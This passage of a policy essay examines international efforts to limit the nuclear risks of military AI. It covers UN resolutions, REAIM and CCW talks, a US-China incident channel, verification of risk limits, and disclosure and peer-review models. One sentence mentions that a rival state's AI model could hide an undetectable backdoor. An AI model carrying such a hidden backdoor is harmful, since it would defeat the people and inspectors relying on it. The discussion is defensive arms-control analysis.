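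Three of the six states that voted against the General Assembly resolution had promised human control in 2022. They may still oppose letting a machine launch missiles, and have rejected the resolution because it covers entire command systems or because it ties human control to disarmament. Even so, General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and most of the states this one addresses do not support it.

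A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5. When a UN committee approved an earlier version in 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States joined them. It has also objected to UN work on civilian AI. When the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American delegate said, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported.

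Russia accepts a role for the UN in civil AI but not in military AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved Russia's resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and the text explicitly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

The 2025 resolution on military AI led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that most of the discussion was about conventional operations. Many participants insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons, and some warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation.

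The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. It was the third such failure in a row. The conference brings together the treaty's five nuclear-armed members and most of the world's other countries, so it would have been a natural place to extend the 2022 promise.

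Support has also weakened at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a blueprint that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

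The longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties agreed to work out an instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* finds growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Even a strict treaty would probably not cover the warning aid or the target-nomination tool, because neither is a weapon.

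### The dialogue between the United States and China

Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit that followed. The United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. China mentioned continuing dialogue and said that AI must stay under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

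After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

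If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who watches AI start an attack and could stop it is involved, so the monitoring envisaged in American targeting doctrine might satisfy the understanding.

The incident channel is more practical. It might help in a situation described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), where AI interferes with a nuclear command network and the victim has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign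 technical staff to the work. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident in nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

A channel also needs someone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should therefore practise with test messages and measure how long each takes to reach the people on duty. In the illustrative timetable, the officer using the warning aid has five minutes, so a notice that takes ten would arrive too late to help.

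*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying he also expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Lonergan considers the dialogue a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control, because it includes no verification or enforcement.

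### Whether a rival could check a numerical limit

Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to go further by agreeing first on the broad goal that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then on numerical limits. The two countries would also lead research into how to estimate the risk and where the methods fail. After reaching a preliminary agreement, they would bring in other states through the Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews, the REAIM summits and talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council.

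A numerical limit would leave each state free to choose its own technology. Saltini and Pan also object to specific promises about AI because such promises would be very hard to verify, but a numerical limit is at least as hard to verify.

In the illustrative event tree, the warning aid's risk is 20 times the limit. The tree multiplies four uncertain figures, so a state could meet the limit by making each one slightly more than twice as favourable (2.115^4 is about 20). An honest analyst could easily be wrong by that much. A rival who saw the whole calculation could call the figures optimistic but could not prove them false. Decades without an accidental launch would not reveal the error either, because a state whose true risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the limit, would still have a 99.5 per cent chance of going 50 years without one.

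Inspectors could check compliance with older arms control agreements by taking physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty that banned Soviet SS-20 missiles but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no equivalent test for AI, because methods for examining the inside of neural networks do not yet give conclusive evidence.

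A state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its software file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors who later computed the same fingerprint from the file would know that it was unchanged, but not whether the warning centre was using it.

A pledge of human control is simpler to state, and inspectors could check parts of it. With access to some of the most secret rooms in the country, they could confirm that two officers sit in a launch centre, or that no cable connects the warning system to the launch system. Inspections would not show how long the officers would have to decide in a crisis or whether they would feel able to refuse.

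The history of nuclear testing suggests that rival states should agree on how to measure compliance with a limit before they rely on it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but estimates from distant seismographs were too uncertain to settle the dispute. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Nobody can measure the risk of accidental launch so directly, so an agreed method for estimating it is even more necessary.

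American and Chinese analysts could begin by assessing an invented system, such as the warning aid, so that they could find disagreements without discussing a real weapon. For example, one team might count a national leader's refusal to launch as a safeguard while the other did not. On the illustrative figures, that choice alone could decide whether the aid meets the limit. European reactor analysts did something similar in the 1980s, when teams from several countries assessed the same reactor system and reached widely different estimates.

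### What a state could show without revealing secrets

States could also exchange information about how they manage risk without revealing how their systems work. The table shows how four kinds of disclosure would apply to the warning aid.

| Disclosure | What the state would show | What it would keep secret | What a rival could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How analysts build the event tree and look for shared causes of failure | The numbers in the tree | Whether analysts used the method |
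| Test procedures | How many trials the aid must pass and who holds the test events | The sensor data and the results | Whether the aid passed |
| Safety organisation | Who can refuse the aid and whom they report to | The systems they review | Whether senior officials overruled them |
| Incident notices | That a false alarm has occurred and which forces moved because of it | The event that fooled the aid | Whether the explanation is true |

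Safety methods are the easiest to share because most of them are already public in civil industry. Sharing them is useful even without trust, since a rival that adopts a better method becomes safer whether or not it admits it had a problem. Outsiders could learn more about how seriously a state takes safety from details of its safety organisation. If a government can't name anyone with the power to refuse a warning system, other states have reason to doubt its seriousness.

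Incident notices are the only item in the table that could help during a crisis, and they are also the easiest to abuse. A state preparing an attack might claim that its bombers had taken off because of a software error. The notice should therefore be backed by something the other side can see for itself, such as the bombers returning to base. Governments may also hesitate to admit a false alarm, because doing so suggests that their systems are easy to fool. Requiring a notice only when forces have visibly moved would limit what governments give away, since the other side may already have seen the movement.

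The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971. Their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could adapt that wording to cover false alarms produced by AI.

Rival states could also copy an arrangement from the end of 1999, when officials feared that computers would mishandle the year 2000 and produce false warnings. For about three weeks, Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado and watched data from US early-warning systems. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

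### Learning from peer review and shared weapon safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries negotiated after the Chernobyl accident, shows how regular disclosure could work. Each party normally reports every three years on how it regulates its civil nuclear power plants. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. A party can withhold information to protect national security, and the discussions are confidential.

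Nuclear-armed states could report on AI in command and control in the same way. They could usefully explain who approves a retrained model, how crews practise without AI, and whether commanders have a source of warning that bypasses it. Su and colleagues recommend setting concrete goals that states can achieve soon, and a first round of reports would be one such goal.

A government can ignore the criticism it receives in peer review. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require stronger protection against large radioactive releases. The parties could not agree on an amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration in 2015. Reactor operators have a commercial reason to help one another, since an accident anywhere damages the whole industry. Rival armed forces share the danger of an accidental war, but each can gain from knowing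 the other's weaknesses, so their reports would probably be more guarded.

Cold War governments sometimes shared safety ideas with their rivals. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised nuclear use, including coded locks, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. He could explain why a weapon should have a lock without revealing how to open one. It is hard to show how much his account influenced Soviet designers, who developed their own controls.

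Sharing equipment is harder than sharing ideas. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but American newspapers reported that Pakistani officials feared any American locks would contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. A state would have even more reason to distrust a rival's AI model, which could contain a backdoor that no inspection would find. Governments should therefore share test procedures and lessons from failures but write their own software.

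### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Campaigners for binding prohibitions see voluntary measures as a way to delay. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, called the new mandate on autonomous weapons "watered-down". The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Recent events support the campaigners' distrust of promises. The United States changed its position on military AI at the UN within a year, after a new president took office, and a treaty would have been harder to abandon.

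States that want limits could also negotiate without those that object. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, after consensus talks had produced only a weak agreement. The resulting treaty reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. This approach looks better for autonomous weapons, which many countries could build, than for nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a treaty on their command systems would achieve little without them. A ban on particular functions is still worth pursuing among the nine, starting with AI that could launch a nuclear weapon by itself.

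The Arms Control Association complained in 2024 that the main initiatives did not adequately address the nuclear risks of decision-support systems. This is still largely true. The 2022 statement and the UN resolution on nuclear command do apply to such systems, but the statement is vague about which actions it covers, and six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. Any new agreement should name warning and planning tools.

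Other critics doubt that rivals will limit themselves at all. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that US–China relations might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. According to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, China's armed forces want AI so that they can act faster than their adversaries. The Pentagon wants it for the same reason.

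These doubts are convincing for measures that give up a military advantage, such as limits on AI that finds missile launchers. A government would need to verify that its rival had complied, and it has no good way to do so. But some measures benefit a state even if its rival cheats. A longer crew review lowers the state's own risk of starting a war by mistake, and a prompt notice makes it less likely that the other side will misread its bombers. Washington and Beijing could adopt these first, because each would gain from them without having to trust the other's calculations.
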